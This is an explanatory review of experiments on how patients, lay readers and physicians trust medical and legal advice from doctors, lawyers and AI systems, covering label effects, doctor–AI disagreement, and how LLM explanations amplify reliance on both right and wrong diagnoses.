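People may hesitate to accept less medical care even when no AI is involved. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, gave 1,185 US adults six imagined recommendations, some from a doctor alone and some from a doctor using a risk calculator or AI. One was to go home from the emergency room because a worsening of heart failure appeared low-risk. The odds of people saying they would follow it were about a quarter of the odds for treating a relative's suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But people were almost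 as reluctant to have a psychiatric evaluation for depression, which means more care, so the reluctance had other causes too.

The more active option is also not always the more cautious one. Prostate cancer treatment can have lasting side effects, and men on active surveillance delay it while having regular check-ups. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, these men's responses did not differ significantly between AI recommendations for treatment and for surveillance. None would fully accept the AI's recommendation for treatment. With only about 110 respondents, all already on surveillance, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results fit a preference for whatever feels safer better than a general preference for more medicine.

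Taking the test whenever either adviser recommends it catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary tests. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. Testing everyone flagged by either would miss only 4% of cancers, but it would also test 19% of healthy patients. If their errors overlap, the policy catches fewer extra cancers and tests fewer extra healthy patients. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful the extra tests are compared with the missed cancers, which a patient looking at one alarming result may not consider.

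Madanay and colleagues worry that radiologists will respond to the asymmetry by agreeing with the AI or advising more tests than they think necessary, to avoid upsetting patients or being sued. Patients would then lose some of the benefit of a second reading, because the radiologist's advice would partly reflect the AI's.

### Explaining a disagreement to the patient

Disagreement can also damage trust when neither option is obviously safer. In *When AI Disagrees*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), 135 US adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. CareBot agreed with the recommendation for some participants and disagreed for others.

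When CareBot disagreed, participants perceived more medical uncertainty, and those who perceived more uncertainty trusted the doctor less. The link between uncertainty and trust is a correlation, because the researchers controlled CareBot's answer but not how uncertain people felt. *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, also reported that disagreement made the doctor seem less professionally autonomous.

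When the AI agreed with Dr. Alex, the doctor's recommendation seemed more credible, but the doctor seemed lazier. Penn State's announcement of the findings, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement, but both of the researchers' own summaries attribute it to agreement. Agreement is also the more plausible cause, since a patient may wonder why a doctor needed a machine to confirm a routine recommendation.

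These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, a little over half of a small group. Disagreement had an especially strong effect on uncertainty among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The effects could be stronger or weaker with a real doctor. A patient who has met the doctor has more reasons to trust them, but also knows that a human is responsible for the advice.

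When a doctor and an AI disagree, Chen recommends that the doctor raise it indirectly, by telling the patient that one of the doctor's tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring and offering to look at them together. Her co-author S. Shyam Sundar recommends pointing out the disagreement and explaining a possible reason for it. For instance, the AI may have learned from mostly white, Western patients, so its result may not apply to someone from another background.

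A patient who hears the indirect version may not realise that the AI reached the opposite conclusion. With Sundar's version, the patient learns of the conflict and gets a reason that, if true, helps show which adviser is right. But a doctor could use the same explanation to dismiss a correct AI result, and most patients would have no way to tell. The experiment tested neither approach.

EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 600 women attending routine screening in Milan one of four hypothetical mammogram reports. When the AI result conflicted with the radiologist's and nothing explained why, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale, the share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, and the share who wanted a second opinion rose from 8.7% to 50%. When the report included an explanatory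 note, trust largely recovered and 25.3% felt anxious.

The women's answers may overstate what they would do, since even in the comparison group 38.7% said they would consider legal action. The larger problem is that a note about the AI's limitations, if it reassures everyone equally, also reassures women whose cancer the AI found and the radiologist missed. An explanation supports well-grounded trust only if it reassures patients more when the radiologist is right than when the AI is, and this experiment could not measure that difference.

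Madanay and colleagues see a problem with any way of presenting the conflict. If patients get both recommendations, they have to choose between two experts. If they get only one, they may be denied a say when both options are medically reasonable.

### Trust in doctors who use AI

A patient may think less of a doctor for using AI, before hearing what the AI concluded. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, showed 1,762 US adults a short profile of "Doctor M", who had average experience treating the illness they imagined having. Some profiles did not mention AI. In others, the doctor did not use it, or used it moderately or extensively, with ChatGPT as the example. Participants then reported how inclined they were to seek the doctor's help, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1.

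The average was 0.63 when the doctor did not use AI, 0.50 when the profile did not mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. The pattern was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties. The penalty for using AI was smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

Doctor M's profile contained little else, so the sentence about AI probably influenced participants more than it would in a real choice of doctor. Naming ChatGPT may also have made participants imagine a doctor typing their symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot, which is different from a radiologist using software built to find lung nodules.

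Physicians face a milder penalty even when they use AI for something other than diagnosis. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,276 adults to rate a physician described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. Ratings of competence and empathy fell too. The drop was not significantly smaller for administration than for diagnosis, so worry about misdiagnosis cannot be the whole explanation.

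Patients can sound more relaxed about their own doctors using AI. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports focus groups in which participants generally said that a doctor's use of AI would not change their opinion of the doctor. Some thought it would show that the doctor was keeping up to date. Many based their trust on years of personal contact, which they would not have with a stranger in an online profile. People in a group discussion may also underestimate how they would react, so the experiments and the focus groups could both be partly right.

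Lower trust does not necessarily stop people from following advice. Across Rossi and colleagues' six scenarios, the odds of trusting a recommendation were about 2.3 times as high when it came from a doctor alone as when the doctor used AI, but the odds of intending to follow it were only about 1.05 times as high. The survey may have encouraged some of the distrust, because participants read in its definition of AI that AI cannot always explain its predictions, while simple risk calculators can.

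How a doctor uses AI also affects patients' trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany in which people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. Among the 489 people in the first experiment, trust in the decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting, 5.28 without AI and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ clearly.

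Many participants worried that a wrong suggestion from the AI would bias the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested that idea. Trust averaged 4.87 when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggested diagnosis together, and 5.35 when the doctor assessed the images independently first, which was close to the 5.17 for a doctor who used no AI. Trust was highest, at about 5.5, when the AI only highlighted features, whichever order the doctor followed.

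The participants were mostly women in their mid-twenties, and many worked while studying, so older patients with eye disease might respond differently. But the participants' preference for an independent first assessment is sound, because a doctor who has already seen the AI's diagnosis may repeat it.

Usually agreeing with AI does not reliably make a doctor more credible. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people saw a profile stating that a doctor's diagnoses matched those of an AI system, or of human experts, 90% of the time. Neither statement had a clear overall effect on the doctor's credibility. Among people who did not strongly believe in the strengths of machines, agreement with AI made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy.

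Schaffernak and colleagues did not tell participants whether the AI agreed with the doctor. That omission matters for their most promising arrangement, in which the doctor gives a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. The patient gets a real second opinion if the two agree. But if they disagree, the patient can see the conflict and may read any change in the doctor's diagnosis as deferring to the AI.

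## Answers from doctors, lawyers and chatbots, with and without labels

In the scan experiments, participants compared short readings that left little room for style. A chatbot's answer to a medical or legal question is longer, and good writing may increase a client's trust in it even if knowing that an AI wrote it reduces that trust.

Researchers separate the influence of the label from that of the text by changing one and holding the other fixed. When everyone reads the same text and only the named author changes, any difference in the ratings is a label effect. A text effect is a difference between the ratings of LLMs' and professionals' answers when readers don't know who wrote them. Text effects partly reflect fluency (how smooth, complete and easy to follow an answer is) and partly content, since one author's answers may be more accurate.

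### The same advice under different names

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) measured the label effect in medicine. Its 2,280 participants read four exchanges between a patient and a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They read that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or an AI and a physician together. Only the last label was true, because ChatGPT-3.5 had drafted every answer and a physician had edited and checked it.

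In the first of two experiments, people rated the advice as slightly more reliable (d = 0.28) and slightly more empathetic (d = 0.27) when the label named a physician than when it named an AI. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand did not differ.

Advice labeled as coming from a physician and AI together ("human + AI") scored about as low as advice labeled as coming from AI alone. Similarly, the same researchers later found, in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, that people trust a physician less after reading that the physician uses AI. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment, with an average of 3.61 when the description did not mention AI and 3.15 to 3.32 when it did.

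The second experiment on labels used a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. It repeated the first result and also found that participants were less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI (d of at least 0.31). Participants could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. This was the only measure of behaviour, and it showed no clear penalty for AI. The share who saved the link was 19.3% when the label named a physician, 18.5% when it named an AI and 22.9% when it named both. Saving a link may show only curiosity, and Reis and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that people would follow an AI's advice.

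### Doctors' answers and GPT-3's, without names

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the text effect in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online platform where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an LLM older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

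Three experiments followed, each with 100 recruits. Each recruit read ten question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source. All the ratings below except validity are on a five-point scale.

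| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Tendency to follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understanding of the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on every measure except the tendency to follow the advice, where the difference could be due to chance. Inaccurate AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, and participants understood them better. Participants judged accurate AI answers valid more often than inaccurate ones, but the gap was only eight percentage points, which would protect few people from bad advice.

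An answer counted as "inaccurate" even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" to its accuracy and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have contained nothing that any physician called wrong. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers from AI and doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who did know rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the readers' trust in "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been less misplaced than the paper's title implies.

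The doctors' answers were also easy to beat. They averaged 47 words, were written for strangers, and sometimes contained typos. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor's answer is much more useful, but it uses more unfamiliar terms, which makes its usefulness harder for a reader to see. Neither answer resembles a consultation, in which a doctor can examine the patient and ask further questions.

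### Why both results can hold

Shekar found that people like AI-written medical advice when they don't know who wrote it. Reis kept the text constant, changed the named author, and found that people distrust advice attributed to AI. These findings are compatible, because the same person can like the text of an AI answer and still distrust it when told that AI wrote it. In Shekar's third experiment, 100 people read answers with randomly assigned labels. They trusted the accurate AI answers more when the label said that a doctor had written them, an effect in the same direction as Reis's, but labels had little effect on most of the other ratings.

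Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both the text of an answer and its label, so both effects can be measured on one scale. They used 65 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, which physicians had answered and researchers had later put to ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 US participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and was told, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written the answer. The table shows how much they trusted the answer, from 1 to 5.

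| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician's text | 3.12 | 2.76 |

ChatGPT's text scored 0.82 points higher than the physician's under either label. The physician label added 0.36 points to either text. A client normally knows which adviser is which, so the relevant comparison is between the two truthful labels:

$$\text{ChatGPT's lead with truthful labels} = 0.82 - 0.36 = 0.46$$

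People therefore trusted ChatGPT's answers more even when they knew the source of each answer. The labels favored the physicians, but by less than the text favored ChatGPT. Ratings of empathy, quality and liking followed the same pattern. If the physicians had written better answers, ChatGPT's text would have given it a smaller advantage, and the same labels could have put the physicians ahead.

The label effect in this study may be somewhat inflated. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed their checks, one of which was to name the stated author correctly. That check would exclude people who pay little attention to the source. The final sample had 978 people who had read the physician label and only 476 who had read the chatbot label. If the researchers assigned the labels evenly, people told that a chatbot wrote the answer failed the checks far more often,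 perhaps because they did not believe the label.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two results from a smaller experiment with a different LLM. The experiment used 75 health questions, with answers from human professionals and from GPT-4. The 142 survey participants, most under 25, trusted GPT-4's answers more than the professionals', and trusted answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI. It made no clear difference whether the questions were general or about symptoms or treatment. Two researchers had checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and removed any that disagreed in topic or contained harmful content, so we can learn little from the experiment about trust in wrong advice.

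The pattern also appears in replies to patients' messages to their clinicians. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 people, who were more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. They were less satisfied when the reply disclosed an AI author than when it named a human one. A health system that wants satisfied patients therefore has an incentive to use AI drafts without disclosing them.

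### Legal advice from three lawyers and ChatGPT

Legal clients reacted to the text in much the same way. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), three UK lawyers and ChatGPT-4o each wrote short answers to 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions people had posted online. Participants read one answer to each problem, half written by lawyers and half by ChatGPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

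| | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, author named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, author hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In both experiments, people were more willing to act on the LLM's advice than on the lawyers' when the advice was unlabelled, but showed no clear preference once they were told the source. The labels mainly raised the lawyers' scores and did not lower the LLM's. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people who saw advice attributed to a lawyer may have thought they ought to trust it.

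However, the evidence that labels changed the preference is weak. The LLM's lead was 0.49 points without labels and 0.12 with them, and the difference between those leads was barely statistically significant. In a second analysis, the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the labels mattered as if they did not, which is very weak support. The preference for the LLM's unlabelled text is better established, because the second experiment found it again with new participants.

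But the "author hidden" condition was flawed because three of the LLM's 18 answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these phrases only for their third experiment, so some participants in the first two read LLM answers written as if by a lawyer. This could have increased the LLM's lead, although it affected only those three answers.

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to come from a lawyer or an LLM. In a random pair of one lawyer's text and one LLM's, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They did slightly better than Shekar's participants did with medical answers, but their ratings would not help much in telling whether a lawyer or an LLM wrote a given answer.

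Mental health clinicians also did about as well as chance at guessing the source of psychological advice in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, which asked them to judge the advice without labels. They gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Since the researchers didn't tell them who wrote it, the clinicians may have decided that an expert wrote an answer because they liked it.

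Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the legal advice was correct, and a few of their examples show why this matters. In one, a client asked about a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The LLM accepted the reference and explained what that section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer thought the client probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained that Act instead.

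In another case, the council had rejected a client's metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The LLM advised the client to comply. The lawyer answered that a fence of permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special restrictions apply, such as those in a conservation area. This suggested that the council might have no power to object. A client with both answers could settle the conflict by checking the facts the lawyer named, such as the fence's height and whether the house is in a conservation area.

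### What readers like about the LLM's text

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants mistook complicated language for good advice. The LLM's legal answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but harder to read. On the Lix readability scale, where 50 means difficult and 60 very difficult, the LLM's texts averaged 72 and the lawyers' 57. The researchers did not test this explanation by matching the two sets for complexity. They mention other possible causes, including the clear structure of LLM answers and lawyers' habit of hedging.

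Complexity doesn't explain the medical results. Shekar's participants said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', although a standard readability formula showed no significant difference in readability. That formula is based on the length of words and sentences, so it wouldn't detect a typing error or a missing step in an explanation. People may prefer formal language in law because it sounds competent, and plain language in medicine because it sounds helpful. Or some other quality, such as good organisation, may appeal to them in both fields.

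Length is a more obvious explanation, since LLMs often write much more than busy professionals. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, the AI's answer was about 290 words long and the human's was 55. Three physiotherapists rated the longer answer as more accurate and more comprehensive, so a reader who preferred it might have been responding to its quality. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, also reports that LLM answers tend to be longer than physicians' answers and that people often judge them more complete or helpful.

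But readers can favor LLM answers even when they aren't longer. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers of about the same length as the professionals'. Shekar's AI answers were about as long as the doctors', and Schneiders's were shorter than the lawyers'. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, satisfaction with clinicians' replies depended on their length, but satisfaction with the AI's replies did not. Readers may dislike very short answers and care little about length once an answer is long enough, which could reconcile these findings.

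Ruben and colleagues had eleven research assistants, who did not know who had written the answers, rate each one on a three-point scale for features such as reassurance and structure. The answers differed most in how hurried they seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. ChatGPT's answers were also more structured, responded more to the patient's particular situation and more often encouraged follow-up. The two sets contained equal amounts of medical jargon.

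A hurried answer from a person is some evidence of carelessness, because attention takes time. This inference does not apply to an LLM, which never has to hurry.

The LLM's advantage may disappear when the human author takes more care and the reader knows the subject. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated responses to complex medical questions without knowing whether a human or an LLM had written them. The human responses scored slightly higher for reliability and clarity, although the overall median was 4 out of 5 for both. Patients might not have preferred the same responses, since they cannot judge reliability as a physician can.

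### When correct advice sounds wrong

Advice can also seem more or less credible because of what it recommends. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) describes a July 2025 study in which 1,502 US adults each judged advice from one of three sources: a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In one scenario a person wanted to lower their cholesterol, and in another a person had chest discomfort.

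Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as eating less saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room. Others read accurate but surprising advice: that full-fat dairy was acceptable if the person ate fewer carbohydrates, or that the discomfort was probably acid reflux rather than a heart attack.

On a five-point scale, credibility averaged 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. The two AI systems did not differ significantly, so describing a system as medically trained did not detectably raise its credibility. Intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. This gap was about as large as the one between the human nurse and ChatGPT, and it did not clearly depend on the source.

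If the penalties for being counterintuitive and for coming from ChatGPT simply add up, intuitive advice from ChatGPT would seem about as credible as counterintuitive advice from a nurse. ChatGPT would come out slightly ahead in the chest pain scenario, where counterintuitive advice lost 0.48 points, compared with 0.20 in the cholesterol scenario. This is an inference from averages, because no participant saw two sources disagree, but it suggests how a client could side with a chatbot against a professional while still trusting professionals more in general.

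The larger penalty in the chest pain scenario may reflect caution as well as surprise. The intuitive advice was also the more cautious advice, and people who compared conflicting scan readings tended to prefer the more cautious option. Someone might believe that reflux is the most likely cause and still think the patient should go to hospital. Participants were less inclined to say that the patient should take the surprising advice than the intuitive advice, and this difference was also larger for chest pain than for cholesterol.

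Landrum and colleagues did not include clearly wrong advice, so their experiment cannot show whether suspicion of surprising advice helps people on balance. That suspicion led participants to undervalue correct recommendations. It might also protect them from a chatbot's stranger mistakes, but not from wrong answers that sound like common sense.

People who were more sceptical of medicine, for example because they believed they understood their health better than most doctors do, rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18). Scepticism had no clear relationship with ratings of ChatGPT or the human nurse. The correlation for the AI nurse is weak, but sceptical clients may be the most ready to overrule a doctor.

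A third scenario asked whether a woman should freeze her eggs, and the advice was neutral, liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning. Landrum and colleagues had expected participants to see less political bias in advice from the AI systems, but participants did not. They found the conservative-leaning advice less credible than the other versions, regardless of its source.

### Newer chatbots and old results

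The LLMs in these experiments are now out of date. Shekar used GPT-3, Reis used ChatGPT-3.5, Sun used GPT-4 and Schneiders used GPT-4o. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a critical experiment that had tested a since-retired model, saying that current models answer health questions significantly better. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but models have improved enough that Shekar's figure of 44% inaccurate answers should not be applied to today's chatbots.

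If newer LLMs' answers are more accurate than a hurried professional's, a text effect in their favor can reflect good judgment. The remaining errors may be harder to notice, though, because more of the surrounding statements are correct and the prose is equally fluent. The label effect Reis found would not change if a newer model had drafted the text, but it could change as people get used to AI. In July 2025, 29% of Landrum's participants still had no experience with generative AI tools, and the meta-analysis of consumer experiments found that aversion to AI has shrunk over time.

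The evidence on how well lay people judge newer chatbot answers is slight. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated several models' replies to patients' questions. The lay people rated all the models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated those answers as more accurate. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With only ten lay raters, either relationship could easily be due to chance.

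*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) analysed 35,055 answers from 41 current models to questions about mental health care. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, which GPT-3's reply about lung surgery did not do. This advice is less useful to a client who has already seen a doctor, because it does not say what to do when that doctor and the chatbot disagree.

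Many chatbots now cite sources too, but this may not help readers tell good answers from bad ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that gave citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the citations made them more willing to follow the LLM whether it was right or wrong.

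| | Physicians saw no supporting source | Physicians saw a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the LLM's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Gave up their own right answer when the LLM was wrong | 8% | 65% |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

The physicians were worse at telling right advice from wrong when they thought a citation supported it. However, they decided for themselves whether it did, so the two columns may also differ in the kinds of question they contain. Lay clients have less knowledge to judge a source, and a citation may sway them even more.

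## An AI explains a skin diagnosis to lay people and doctors

Readers often prefer an AI's text when they don't know who wrote it, but that doesn't show whether the text leads them to the right answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. The study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians as its main participants, and 320 medical students for comparison.

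The lay people first had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person then classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a nevus, a harmless mole. The researchers chose each person's photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12, which was close to its real accuracy.

Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the diagnosis, a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and a fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images.

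An image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to explain it to a lay person. They gave GPT-4V wrong diagnoses in the same way as right ones, so it wrote reasons for whichever diagnosis it received. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

About half the participants judged each photograph alone before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, although copying the AI every time would have given them 83.3%.

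### Larger gains and larger losses

The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's explanations led to both the largest gain and the largest loss. Each was about one and a half times as large as with the plain diagnosis, as if people had simply followed the AI more often.

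The evidence for this amplification is moderate. The LLM group's extra gain of 4.8 points over the plain diagnosis and its extra loss of 6.5 points could each be due to chance. But the gap between the results for right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with the LLM's explanations and 23.2 without any, a statistically significant difference.

The wrong explanations rarely contained invented details. More often they cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see some asymmetry in the photograph but does not know how much a harmless mole can have.

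The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated them for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, even poorly rated LLM explanations raised lay people's accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or sets of similar images did. When the AI was wrong, the LLM's explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

### How often the AI must be right

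The gain and the loss can be combined to find how accurate the AI must be for its advice to help on average. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the gain and loss from an LLM-explained diagnosis cancel out when

$$13.4 \times p = 21.1 \times (1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{21.1}{13.4 + 21.1} \approx 0.61$$

To break even, the AI must therefore be right in about 61% of cases (62% with the rounded figures of 13 and 21). The other three kinds of support break even at between 61% and 63%. The LLM's explanation is better than the plain diagnosis only if the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases, because the explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong.

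This sum counts every mistake as equally bad. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The AI's advice reduced false alarms but did not clearly help people find more cancers. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people worry about in everyday life.

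The calculation also assumes that people would react to each answer the same way if the AI were less accurate, but someone who noticed several mistakes might stop following its advice.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author at MIT, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. That is true per photograph, but people who start out mostly right have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, so the larger loss does not mean that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice.

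Suppose people were right 70% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was right, only the other 30% of answers could improve, so a gain of 13.4 points means people switched in about 45% of those cases. When the AI was wrong, 70% of answers could get worse, so a loss of 21.1 points means they switched in about 30% of those cases. On this assumption, they followed right advice about 15 points more often than wrong advice, close to the 14 points in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues. The difference would be smaller if the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people, and would disappear if people had been right about only 38% of those photographs.

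The participants started from their own guess, whereas a client with conflicting advice may start from a doctor's answer. If clients switched at the same rates as the participants, and their doctor was right 80% of the time whether or not the AI was right, the AI would have to be right in 73% of cases to help. If the doctor was right 90% of the time, the AI would have to be right in 86% of cases. An AI as accurate as this one (83%) would help the first doctor's patients and slightly harm the second's. Patients may be less willing to give up a doctor's diagnosis than their own guess, which would make both effects smaller.

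### Physicians and medical students

The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph with no patient history or physical examination. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With it, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong AI answers hardly affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an announcement from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall.

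But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time. Even if they had copied every mistake, their accuracy could not have fallen by 21.1 points, as lay people's did when the LLM explained a wrong diagnosis.

The physicians also relied too little on the AI when it was right. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time, less than half the AI's rate. They were more willing to list its answer among their three diagnoses than to put it first, since the share of cases in which any of the three was correct rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

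The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians. The share was lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

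These results fit the idea that training protects people from an AI's mistakes, but they could also mean that physicians pay less attention to AI in general. The paper's estimates of resilience do not rise steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI says that resilience rose directly with it. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were clearly less deferential than those with one to three years, but people with more than 20 years were not.

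The "deferential" label also partly measures skill. A lay person who ignored the AI would still count as deferential if they misjudged both of the photographs that it got wrong, and someone guessing at random would do that a quarter of the time. Less accurate people are therefore more likely to get the label, whether or not they follow the AI. This weakens another of the paper's findings, that deferential lay people were less accurate than the others before they saw the AI's answer (65.8% versus 72.5%).

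Physicians improved most with the plain diagnosis, by 25.8 points, and least with the LLM's explanation, by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. But physicians who read the explanations were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

### Checking an explanation or believing it

Xu attributes the difference to experts and lay people using explanations for different purposes. A physician usually has a diagnosis in mind already and can compare the explanation with what they know. A lay person has little to compare it with, so they can come to treat the explanation as part of the evidence for the diagnosis. The experiment did not test this account directly, since it did not measure how people used the explanations.

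Other experiments suggest that expertise offers only partial protection. The dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* were mostly right on their own. They adopted the LLM's answer in 64% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own right answer in 35% of cases where the LLM was wrong. This 29-point difference is larger than the 15 points estimated above for lay people.

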